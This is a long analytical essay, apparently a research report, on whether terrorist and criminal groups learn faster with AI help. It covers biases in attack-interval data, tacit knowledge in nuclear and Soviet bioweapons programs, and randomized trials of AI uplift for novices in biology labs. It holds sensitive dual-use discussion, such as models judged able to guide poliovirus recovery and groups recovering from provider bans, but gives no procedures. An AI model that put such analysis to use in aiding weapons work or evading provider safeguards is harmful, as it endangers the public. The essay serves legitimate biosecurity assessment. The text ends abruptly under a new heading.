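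Averages across groups can improve even if no group does, as in the Colombian drug trade. If five groups attack every 20 days and five others every 200 days, the average interval is 110 days. If the slow groups all give up after their third attack, the average for later attacks is 20 days. This survivorship bias is a serious concern in Clauset and Gleditsch's data because only 23% of their organizations carried out more than 10 attacks. Many of the groups counted in the median of 124 days had disappeared long before a 25th attack.

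Clauset and Gleditsch therefore looked separately at the four organizations with the most recorded attacks: the FARC, the Taliban, ETA and Hamas. The median interval between attacks for these four fell from 433 days at the start to 4 days at the end of the data. Groups dropping out of the data cannot explain this fall, since each of the four sped up. But Clauset and Gleditsch chose these groups because they had attacked so often, and a group with hundreds of attacks is bound to have many short intervals. The four are therefore weak evidence of what a typical group would have done if it had survived.

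A provider's records of AI misuse can overstate or understate users' skill. People who fail and lose interest disappear from the records, so those who remain look more skilled. People who learn to avoid detection also disappear, which leaves the less skilled users in the records.

A group's targets can also change. A gang of fraudsters that switches from banks to small charities may earn more with the same skills or even with worse ones. For AI misuse, the equivalent of an easier target may be a simpler request or a provider with weaker safeguards. Targets also adapt. In the drone campaign, the people under attack used vehicles less after strikes on vehicles had peaked, so fewer strikes on vehicles would not mean the drone operators had become less competent.

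Better detection is harder to rule out, because it changes which attacks are recorded. The database that Clauset and Gleditsch used covered mainly international attacks until 1998, when it expanded to include domestic ones in much of the world. A group that had bombed its own capital every month since 1995 could therefore appear to start attacking suddenly in 1998. To check for this, they separated the groups whose first recorded attack came before 1998 from those that started later. They estimated b at 1.0 for the earlier groups and 1.3 for the later ones. The later groups are the more useful test because the wider rules applied throughout their recorded histories, and they sped up at least as much as the earlier groups.

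When an AI provider improves its classifiers or gets better at linking accounts, it will find more attempts by a group even if the group has not changed. The intervals between known attempts will also shrink, which can be mistaken for learning.

### What would show learning in AI misuse?

Learning is difficult to isolate even in large datasets on ordinary users. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) used one week of data from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points within the same kinds of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the country.

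Anthropic concludes that the pattern is consistent with people learning through practice. It acknowledges that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start and people who got poor results may have left. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The adjustments account fairly well for different tasks and better models, but they cannot show that any particular person improved.

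To show that a group is learning, an analyst has to follow the same group over time, which means linking the accounts it uses and separating its activity from that of anyone who shares them. The analyst should also know roughly how many people and agents are at work, to measure effort per result. For a group that uses agents, the number of tries or hours of human work needed for a usable result is a better measure than the time between attempts, which can shrink because more agents are running.

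The attempts must also be comparable in difficulty. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), which follows ordinary chatbot users over many sessions, finds that their phrasing gradually settles down while they keep bringing new kinds of request. To check that the phrasing converged, the researchers compared each user's sessions in their actual order with the same sessions in random order. A user's polished and consistent prompts may therefore be a habit, and a success in the tenth session may come from an easier task.

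A group's results can improve by chance even when its skill stays the same. If the results of three attempts varied at random, each attempt would be better than the last one time in six, because three results can be arranged in six ways. With five attempts, this would happen only one time in 120. Most known cases of misuse involve so few comparable attempts that a run of improvement could easily be chance.

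The analyst should compare attempts made with the same model version, or adjust for the change. The simplest adjustment is to measure how much the new model helps people with no experience and subtract that from the group's improvement. This is imperfect because experienced users may benefit more from a new model than beginners do. For example, someone who knows how to check answers can make better use of a model that produces more of them.

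The record also has to include failures. Johnson and colleagues counted only fatal days, so a group that failed ten times between successes could look the same as one that hardly ever failed. An AI provider can at least count the requests its model refused and the code that did not run, though it rarely sees what happened afterwards.

Finally, the improvement should survive a disruption. Suppose the group that went from 16 tries to 8 loses its accounts and returns on the same model. If it again needs about 8 tries for a comparable task, it has kept what it learned. If it needs 16, the improvement probably depended on the saved conversations and files it lost. Surviving a ban does not show that the group could manage without a particular member, as the IRA's mortar-makers did after Gabriel Cleary was captured.

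## Which skills cannot be learned from text alone?

A group can lose tacit knowledge when a skilled member leaves. It may also struggle to get such knowledge from AI, because chatbots mostly provide text. If weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, even a group with an excellent model would have to learn slowly, through practice or from people who already have the skill.

### Where the idea comes from

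The chemist Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by observing that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared governments would try to plan research and argued that only people who had practiced science could manage it.

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, which seemed to him more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. He later followed a dispute about how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating. Physicists in Moscow had reported extraordinarily long times for about 20 years, with measurements of up to 400 million on the usual scale. Nobody in the West got much above 50 million, and some Western scientists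 doubted the Russian figures.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a Glasgow team finally measured a high Q, or quality factor, in sapphire. Team members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high value. The physicist returned in 1999, and after another week in the laboratory they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team soon repeated the result at Stanford without any Russian present.

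The Glasgow physicists said they had mainly learned patience from their visitor. They used to accept a value if several runs in one morning agreed, whereas he would go on making tiny changes for days. He also pumped less air out of the chamber during trial runs, which halved the preparation time and allowed more tries. These habits are easy to write down once somebody has noticed that they matter.

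In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", for example because an expert is keeping a secret or does not realize what a learner needs to hear. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a community and is picked up by taking part, such as a master baker's knowledge of how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with an expert to get any of them.

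| Kind of tacit knowledge | Example | Could someone put it into words? | What an AI adviser might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | A setting that nobody thought to publish | Yes, a piece at a time | The missing detail, if the model's training data contained it |
| Somatic | How hard to press with a hand tool | In principle, but the reader still has to practice | A description, and comments on the user's attempts |
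| Collective | What a profession accepts as a good result | Not as far as Collins can foresee | Hard to say, since models train on much of what communities write |

Tacit skill can also become unnecessary. When biologists began using PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Dennis points out that laboratories now buy a machine. A skill that kept amateurs out 30 years ago may no longer be an obstacle.

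### Copying the atomic bomb

The best-known application to weapons is *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995). It starts with Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who in June 1945 gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

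MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that much of the skill needed to make nuclear weapons exists only in the people who have it. If those people died without training successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and anyone who wanted to build them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

The Soviet case is hard to interpret because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. Dennis gives an example without that complication. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952 and gave its designers all of the first laboratory's written knowledge, but their first two tests failed. However, Livermore was trying new designs, which might have failed even with more experienced staff.

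Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons program, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. MacKenzie and Spinardi say their research does not rule out people who are willing to take short cuts building a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. This exception matters for terrorism because a terrorist group does not need a weapon that meets an army's standards.

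### Techne and mētis

Michael Kenney used two Greek words to make a similar distinction about terrorists' knowledge. Techne is technical knowledge that a teacher can break down into explicit steps and that is the same everywhere. Mētis is practical cunning that people develop through practice, and it varies from place to place.

Kenney's article for the National Institute of Justice illustrates the difference with two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Both had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda originally meant them to be pilots. But they struggled even to rent an apartment in southern California and needed help from English-speaking residents. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years.

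Kenney (2010) concludes in *Beyond the Internet* that the internet lets militants share a lot of techne but is not much use for spreading mētis. AI may have weakened this conclusion. A chatbot can translate, explain how to rent an apartment and help with the application, so it could have supplied some of what al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar lacked. It would be less useful for noticing that a neighbor had become suspicious.

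### An online course in 2011

Al-Qaeda's supporters tried to teach bomb-making over the internet well before chatbots could help. *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'* (Stenersen, 2013) examines a course that began on a jihadist forum in April 2011. An assistant posted lessons on behalf of a self-proclaimed explosives expert, set homework and answered questions. The thread had 19,198 views, but only 58 forum members posted in it, nine of them regularly, and six submitted answers to the exam.

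After about two weeks, the expert reportedly lost his internet access. The assistant continued alone until he also disappeared. The organized course ended after ten lessons, just over a month after it began. Stenersen could not see private messages or find out whether any student built anything.

Stenersen saw the dependence on one or two instructors as the main weakness of such courses. A chatbot does not have this weakness, although a provider can ban the student. It also removes what she describes as a major hurdle for hobbyist bomb-makers, not knowing where to start. But most people who looked at the 2011 course did not do the work even while a teacher was available, and a better teacher may not change that.

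### The case that AI leaves the barrier in place

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) argues that with every new biological technology since the 1980s, people have seen that it makes information or equipment easier to get and wrongly concluded that untrained people can now make weapons.

Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia, and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was supposed to produce it. The plant's staff received extensive protocols and samples but could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Achieving production took five years, including three spent adapting the process to the plant's equipment, its staff's knowledge and local conditions. The finished weapon differed from the Russian original. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet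 Bioweapons Development*, Vogel studied a former production facility in Kazakhstan and concluded that money, recipes and equipment are not enough.

Ouagrham-Gormley attributes such delays to the way a program's skill is spread across individuals, teams and the organization. Individuals have personal knowledge, some of it unconscious, which they pass on by working beside someone for a long time. A team has communal knowledge, which its members create together and no one member has in full. An organization has work habits that help or hinder learning. If a team breaks up, each member keeps only a personal share, and the communal knowledge tends to disappear. A group could therefore lose a skill even if the police caught only some of the people who had it.

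In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique. He mastered it there but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. She also says that smallpox experts at Vector, a Soviet weapons facility, needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with instruction from scientists who already did it.

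On this view, a chatbot's instructions have the same limits as the Stepnogorsk protocols. They are explicit knowledge, so even perfect ones would not give the reader laboratory skills, and they would still need adapting to a different building. Ouagrham-Gormley also criticizes assessments that consider only the design of a biological agent. A weapon must also be produced, tested and delivered, and each stage requires different skills.

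Stepnogorsk is strong evidence that those particular documents were insufficient, but weaker evidence that no written help would have worked. The visiting scientists may have supplied a good deal of relational knowledge, which they could have put in a letter if anyone had known what to ask. The plant also had to meet the demands of a military program, and a small group might settle for far less.

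### The case that the barrier is overrated

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argues that tacit knowledge gives a false sense of security. According to the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily articulate, so anything someone puts into words is no longer tacit. They then break practical skill into smaller "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and carrying out technical procedures, and ask whether a model can give useful guidance on each.

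Their main human example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed government offices in Oslo in July 2011 and then attacked a youth camp. Breivik had no formal scientific training and taught himself to make explosives, mainly from online sources. He kept notes that were partly a laboratory record and partly a guide for others. According to Stenersen, he claimed to have spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying instructions, then two months manufacturing.

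The instructions did not cover everything, so Breivik had to choose between methods, work with what he could get and solve problems as they came up. He did this without an expert beside him or an AI to ask. Brent and McKelvey argue that his work was considerably more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. If they are right, a motivated amateur with a modern chatbot should be able to go further than most safety assessments assume.

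They also tested the advice of Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, and judged that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They assessed the guidance, not whether a beginner could follow it. But these models are now two years old, and newer ones are much more capable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), also argues that tests neglect people who already have some skill. A model that cannot turn a beginner into a virologist might still help a virologist with an unfamiliar task.

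*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) also supports the claim that models can put hidden expertise into words. It reports that models can find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into steps for novices. This method relies on a record of those decisions, so it may not work as well for manual skills, where details such as hand pressure usually aren't recorded.

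AI companies have tried to test models for tacit knowledge directly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions about details that are obscure to people outside the field or to anyone who has not tried the procedure. No model tested beat the experts' consensus score of 80%, but all beat 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs. The results partly support Brent and McKelvey, because the models answered many questions that supposedly require experience, but a written question can only test knowledge that someone has already put into words.

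### Does Breivik's case carry over to biology?

Brent and McKelvey chose Breivik because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many people studied similar material and gave up. Stenersen describes some who did much worse, such as José Padilla, an al-Qaeda recruit who proposed to build a nuclear bomb from recipes he had found on the internet. His superiors told him to plan a conventional attack instead. Breivik's success disproves the claim that an amateur can never do such work alone, but it is little evidence of how often an amateur would manage it.

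Breivik also practiced for two months, and he seems to have acquired tacit skill by trial and error rather than succeeded without it. His case counts against the view that a teacher is necessary, but it is consistent with Kenney's claim that people gain mētis by doing.

The comparison with viruses is harder to assess because complexity is not the same as tacitness. A procedure with one step that nobody can describe well can be harder to learn from text than one with a hundred easily described steps. Chemical ingredients also do not mutate or die if someone handles them badly. The Belgian researcher had an expert teacher and only one technique to learn, yet a change of laboratory was enough to make him fail. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that experience with one organism does not transfer well to another, so a group that changes organisms after a failure, as Aum Shinrikyo did, must relearn much of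 the work.

Breivik's case therefore shows more about what a patient person can teach himself than about how difficult biology is. To apply it to biology, Brent and McKelvey would need evidence that untrained people have learned delicate biological work from text.

### Can a beginner spot a wrong answer?

Ouagrham-Gormley's strongest objection to AI advice is that beginners cannot check it. She cites experiments in which AI-generated protocols contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Beginners had the same trouble with older material. In 2005 a member of a would-be terrorist cell in Ohio wanted to train recruits with a video that Stenersen considers too advanced for beginners. The cell then relied for training on a former soldier who turned out to be working for the FBI.

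A beginner can now ask another model to check the answer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that leading models were better than human experts at finding errors in written biological protocols. Such a check should catch many mistakes, though two models with similar training may miss the same one. It will not help if the protocol is correct and the fault lies in the user's technique or supplies.

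*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. If so, a group with one mediocre biology graduate might benefit more than a larger group with none.

### How does an adviser differ from a manual?

Manual writers have to guess what readers will need to know. Collins found that experts often guess badly because they do not realize which details matter to a learner, while the learner does not know what to ask. A chatbot may fill this gap. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) noted early on that, unlike a search engine, a model can point out variables the user did not think to ask about. Bengio and colleagues report that models can also help users troubleshoot in real time by video and audio, and supply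 some kinds of tacit knowledge.

An AI model can respond when an attempt fails, which the written protocols at Stepnogorsk could not do, but its advice depends on what it can find out about the failure. When the Glasgow physicists got a low reading, the cause could have been the crystal or the way they had hung it. Their Russian colleague could look at the apparatus, make a small change and see whether the reading improved. A camera gives a model some of this information, but not how something feels in the hand or whether the water is unsuitable.

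An adviser may reduce how many times a group fails before it succeeds, without making each attempt quicker. How much this helps depends on how long an attempt takes.

### Digital and physical work

In software, an attempt can take seconds. The program runs or produces an error message, which the user can give to the model. An agent can repeat this cycle without the user. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, points to "vibe coders", people with little programming knowledge who build apps by describing what they want. They can succeed without understanding the code because the computer shows them when something has gone wrong.

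Suppose a beginner needs 20 tries to get something right, and good advice reduces this to 10. The advice saves 100 minutes if each try takes ten minutes at a computer, and 30 weeks if each try takes three weeks in a laboratory. Advice can save far more time in physical work, but a group working in a laboratory still has 30 weeks of work to do, during which it can run out of supplies, injure its members or attract the police.

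Physical feedback can also be hard to interpret, since a culture can fail without showing why. Even a clear result is useless if people ignore it, as Aum's leaders did with their tests on mice.

Some digital work also has slow feedback. Malicious code may run on the attacker's own machine but fail against a real target. An intruder who trips an alarm may not find out until the police arrive, and a fraudster has to wait for people to reply. Fast feedback mostly helps attackers get useful output from a model, and helps less with using that output in an operation.

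Biology research suggests a similar divide. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models raised novices' performance on computer-based tasks, often to expert level or above. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) warns that strong test scores may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory.

If the missing knowledge is mostly relational, beginners who can question a model after each failure should soon do much better at lab work than beginners who have only the internet. If it is mostly manual skill or specific to one laboratory, the beginners with a model should explain their failures better but succeed only slightly more often.

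## Do beginners with AI improve faster over repeated attempts?

A trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, came close to testing these predictions in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

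### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Participants first learned to measure small volumes of liquid. They then tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, make a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core sequence because building a virus from its genetic code requires all three skills.

The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Scientists judged whether each sample met the goal, without knowing which group it came from. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without classifiers to block their questions.

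| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI | Median attempts to succeed, with AI | Median attempts to succeed, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 5 | 8 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 3 | 4 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Making the virus | 18% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 2 | 2 |

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can change a result based on such small numbers.

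The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large favoring AI would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. But the researchers compared the groups on several tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one large gap would appear by chance.

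After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The estimated probability that it helped at all was about 86%. The upper limit is more useful because it makes it unlikely that AI in mid-2025 tripled a beginner's chances.

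The AI group also got further before failing. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on every step except the last one in the DNA task.

Success was concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, 14 people completed the DNA task, nine made the virus, and five did both. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, fewer than two people would be expected to do both. Attendance explains some of this, because 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Aptitude probably matters too, since people's odds of growing the cells nearly doubled for each standard deviation they scored above average on a test of abstract reasoning. A malicious group may need only one capable person, so the average beginner's results are a poor guide to what a group could do.

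### Is this a learning curve?

The trial is the closest thing to a measured learning curve for AI-assisted laboratory work. The same people repeated the same tasks, the standard of success was fixed, and the trial had a randomly chosen comparison group. Records of real misuse rarely have any of these features.

In the two tasks that most people completed, the AI group needed fewer attempts than the internet group. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, counting everyone who never succeeded as finishing on the last day. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. Participants could work on several tasks at once, so these times partly reflect how they divided their days.

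AI could reduce the number of attempts people need by giving them a better start, without helping them improve faster. Suppose nobody learns anything, and each attempt at growing cells has an 18% chance of success without AI and a 25% chance with it. If everyone keeps trying, the median person succeeds on the fourth attempt without AI and on the third with it, as in the trial. To fit a progress curve, the researchers would need to know how close each failed attempt came to success. They would also need to ask people to repeat a task after succeeding, to see whether the second success came more easily.

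The harder tasks provide even less information about improvement. Between 5 and 14 people in each group succeeded at each task, typically in two attempts, which are too few to show a rate of improvement.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, far more than did. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It therefore cannot rule out that AI gave a useful amount of help.

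The conditions were also easier than a real group's in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. But they could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, whereas members of a group could share discoveries and give each task to whoever was best at it. The trial measured how individuals learn, so it does not show whether a group would keep a skill when a member left.

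### Why did AI not help more?

Heavy AI users did not do clearly better than light users. Hong and colleagues could test this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Those whose use was one standard deviation above average had about 1.4 times the odds of success, but the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 2.7, which is compatible with a large benefit or none. People who are stuck may also ask the AI more questions, which would hide a benefit.

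Between the second and the last week, participants with access to AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This makes sense if part of the difficulty was tacit knowledge, since a video can show what healthy cells look like or how someone holds a tool.

Some participants may not have learned to use AI well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model find a fault. In a piece for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, a member of the trial's team suggests that many people are slow to learn to use AI well. If so, a longer trial might have found a larger effect, because participants would have been learning to use AI as well as to do the task.

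*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task and found that bad advice was another cause. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had chosen the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which made it seem that most of them had a good plan but lacked the manual skill to carry it out.

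The notebooks showed that many people had requested several sets of materials, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%).

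The higher figure is an upper estimate, because people who chose the right plan may also have been more careful with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others might have made a manual error even with the right plan. Their finding still matters for repeated attempts, because practice helps someone with a workable plan but not someone who starts with the wrong materials, as Aum Shinrikyo did. That person needs to discover that the plan is wrong, and may have got it from the same model they could use to find the error.

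### Faster progress at a computer

Beginners gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks than on hands-on ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a scientific background and could program, and most did a single task, either with AI or without it.

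Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and more than 17% with it, or somewhat more than three times as high. The researchers describe this as a fourfold improvement, but that figure compares odds.

Participants recorded their best answer at regular intervals, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. On most tests, the answers of people with AI improved over time, while those of people without it hardly changed. This improvement happened while people worked on a single problem, so it does not necessarily show faster learning. A person who keeps asking a model about the same question may get a better answer without becoming any better at the next one. The staff who ran the sessions did not have the answers to most of the tests, so they could not have told participants what they had got wrong.

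AI did not help on a virology task for which everyone received the most important research paper in advance. People with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests, which complicates this result. But the result fits the idea that a group with a good manual already has some of what a chatbot would provide.

The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while beginners using them scored 25%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Beginners evidently had a lot to gain from learning to use AI, even if they learned no biology.

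Participants were also bad at judging their own answers. When people with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without it. In a laboratory, such overconfidence could lead a group to spend weeks on an experiment that had no chance of working.

### Two attempts at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial that compared first and second attempts directly. The researchers asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a three-day task with bacteria. Half could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

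On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded and one of the five without it. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt, which made the totals four and two. (The paper gives the second total as three, but this conflicts with its own count.)

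In the second attempt, human experts advised anyone who got stuck, so it is not a fair test of how people learn with AI. The researchers' observations are more useful. In an early version of the trial, volunteers talked to a model that took visual and audio input, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had no such button. The text model in the final version seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long that people lost time searching for the relevant part.

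Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should record in detail what people do rather than aim mainly for statistical significance. Detailed records would help researchers study learning, since they could show what a person changed between attempts. But a study also needs enough participants to show that AI caused the change.

### What about newer models?

Models have improved a great deal since these trials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled people in the DNA task, and handled badly written questions better. The researchers think a new trial could show a larger effect.

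*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on planning similar work, without human participants. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable laboratory plan in 27% of cases. Most failures were near misses in which the model left out a check that an experienced biologist would routinely make.

Repetition helped, but less than the 27% success rate per attempt would suggest. With ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, the model solved 36 at least once. It would have solved about 48 if every attempt had had an independent 27% chance of success. Some tasks were evidently much harder for the model than others, and further attempts at those mostly failed. A beginner would also have to recognize the correct plan among the ten or test them one after another in the laboratory. A 2026 model may therefore avoid the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found and still give a beginner a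 plan that fails for another reason.

There is less evidence from people using 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Some used the company's new model, Beam, and others used a competitor, Kimi K3. The researchers checked the plans for 14 elements that a successful procedure would need, but nobody tested them in practice.

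Reflection concludes that neither model gives beginners material help, but it bases this on a few participants, one of whom had a result far from the rest. Data this limited leaves the size of the effect uncertain and doesn't show that it is small. The trial was also designed to test whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, and finding no difference between them would not show that neither helps. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and those trials should be more informative.

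Trials of this kind are always likely to lag behind the newest models. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the Cambridge trial was running. The trial took four people more than a year to prepare and carry out, and it cost $1.9 million. The METR post proposes a series of large trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether cheaper tests of each new model can be trusted.

Safeguards make the results harder to apply to real groups. Participants in Cambridge used models without classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the generally available form, has additional safeguards against certain biology tasks, so a group using it might get less help than participants in a trial of the unrestricted model. However, about 90% of the AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave no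 sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty.

Even a large effect in a trial would not necessarily mean an equally large increase in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future version of the Cambridge trial in which AI made success five times as likely with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

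### What remains when the AI is gone?

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues worked with 573 consultants to test whether people keep the skill they show with AI. They gave some of the consultants ChatGPT, and training in how to use it, for data science tasks outside their usual skills. ChatGPT could not solve these tasks by itself, so the consultants had to contribute.

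The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher on all three tasks than those without it, but lower than professional data scientists. Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used it earlier did any better. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

This experiment is a limited guide to how malicious groups learn. The consultants had little reason to memorize what they were doing, and someone who works on the same problem for a year would probably remember more. Answering questions is also different from doing the task again, since a consultant who couldn't explain a method might still be able to reuse code that had worked.

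AI can help people learn when a teacher designs it for that purpose. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly chose which courses would introduce an AI tool. Fifty classes joined in three groups between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and some courses took part again in later terms. Instructors had to say how they would measure learning before they knew whether their course would get the tool, so they could not later choose a measure that made it look good.

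The two results are compatible because a university course is meant to teach students, while the consultants needed to finish a task. Most malicious groups are in the consultants' position, since they want working code or a convincing message. Deferring to the model, which Zhang and colleagues associated with better scores, may also be a poor way to learn. A group could ask a chatbot to teach its members, but this would take longer than asking it for the answer.

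People may keep more skill from doing laboratory work with AI than from doing data science with it. A model can write a program, but the participants in Cambridge had to handle the cells themselves, and they probably kept some of that skill. Hong and colleagues did not test this. They could have taken AI away from half of the AI group for the last two weeks and asked everyone to grow a new batch of cells. If those who lost AI then needed as many attempts as complete beginners, their earlier success had depended on the model. If they needed only slightly more attempts than those who still had AI, most of the skill was their own.

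The harm to a group that lost access to the model would depend on what it was doing at the time. If it had written down a routine that worked, it could carry on much as before. If it was still trying to find out why something had failed, it would lose the model it relied on for advice, and its members might know little more about the problem than when they started. New recruits would also be affected, because members who had always asked the model could not teach them skills they had not learned themselves.

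However, practice in asking precise questions and checking answers should carry over to whichever model the group uses next. A group that has become good at using AI could therefore recover quickly from a ban, even if its members have learned little about biology or programming.

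## What have terrorists learned to do with AI?

In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, a regular user of a chat server run by the Islamic State said he had asked it how best to "establish the Caliphate". According to CREST, a British research center that studies security threats, he posted the answer and called it "smarter than most activists". Getting access to a model and an answer from it was evidently easy from the start, but using the answers in an operation is harder, and there is much less evidence about it.

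Most of the public evidence concerns propaganda, partly because groups publish their propaganda and hide their attack plans. According to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), experts until recently mostly inferred what militants did with AI from traces in online forums and Telegram groups. The public record therefore probably overstates propaganda's share of terrorists' AI use.

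### Propaganda and translation

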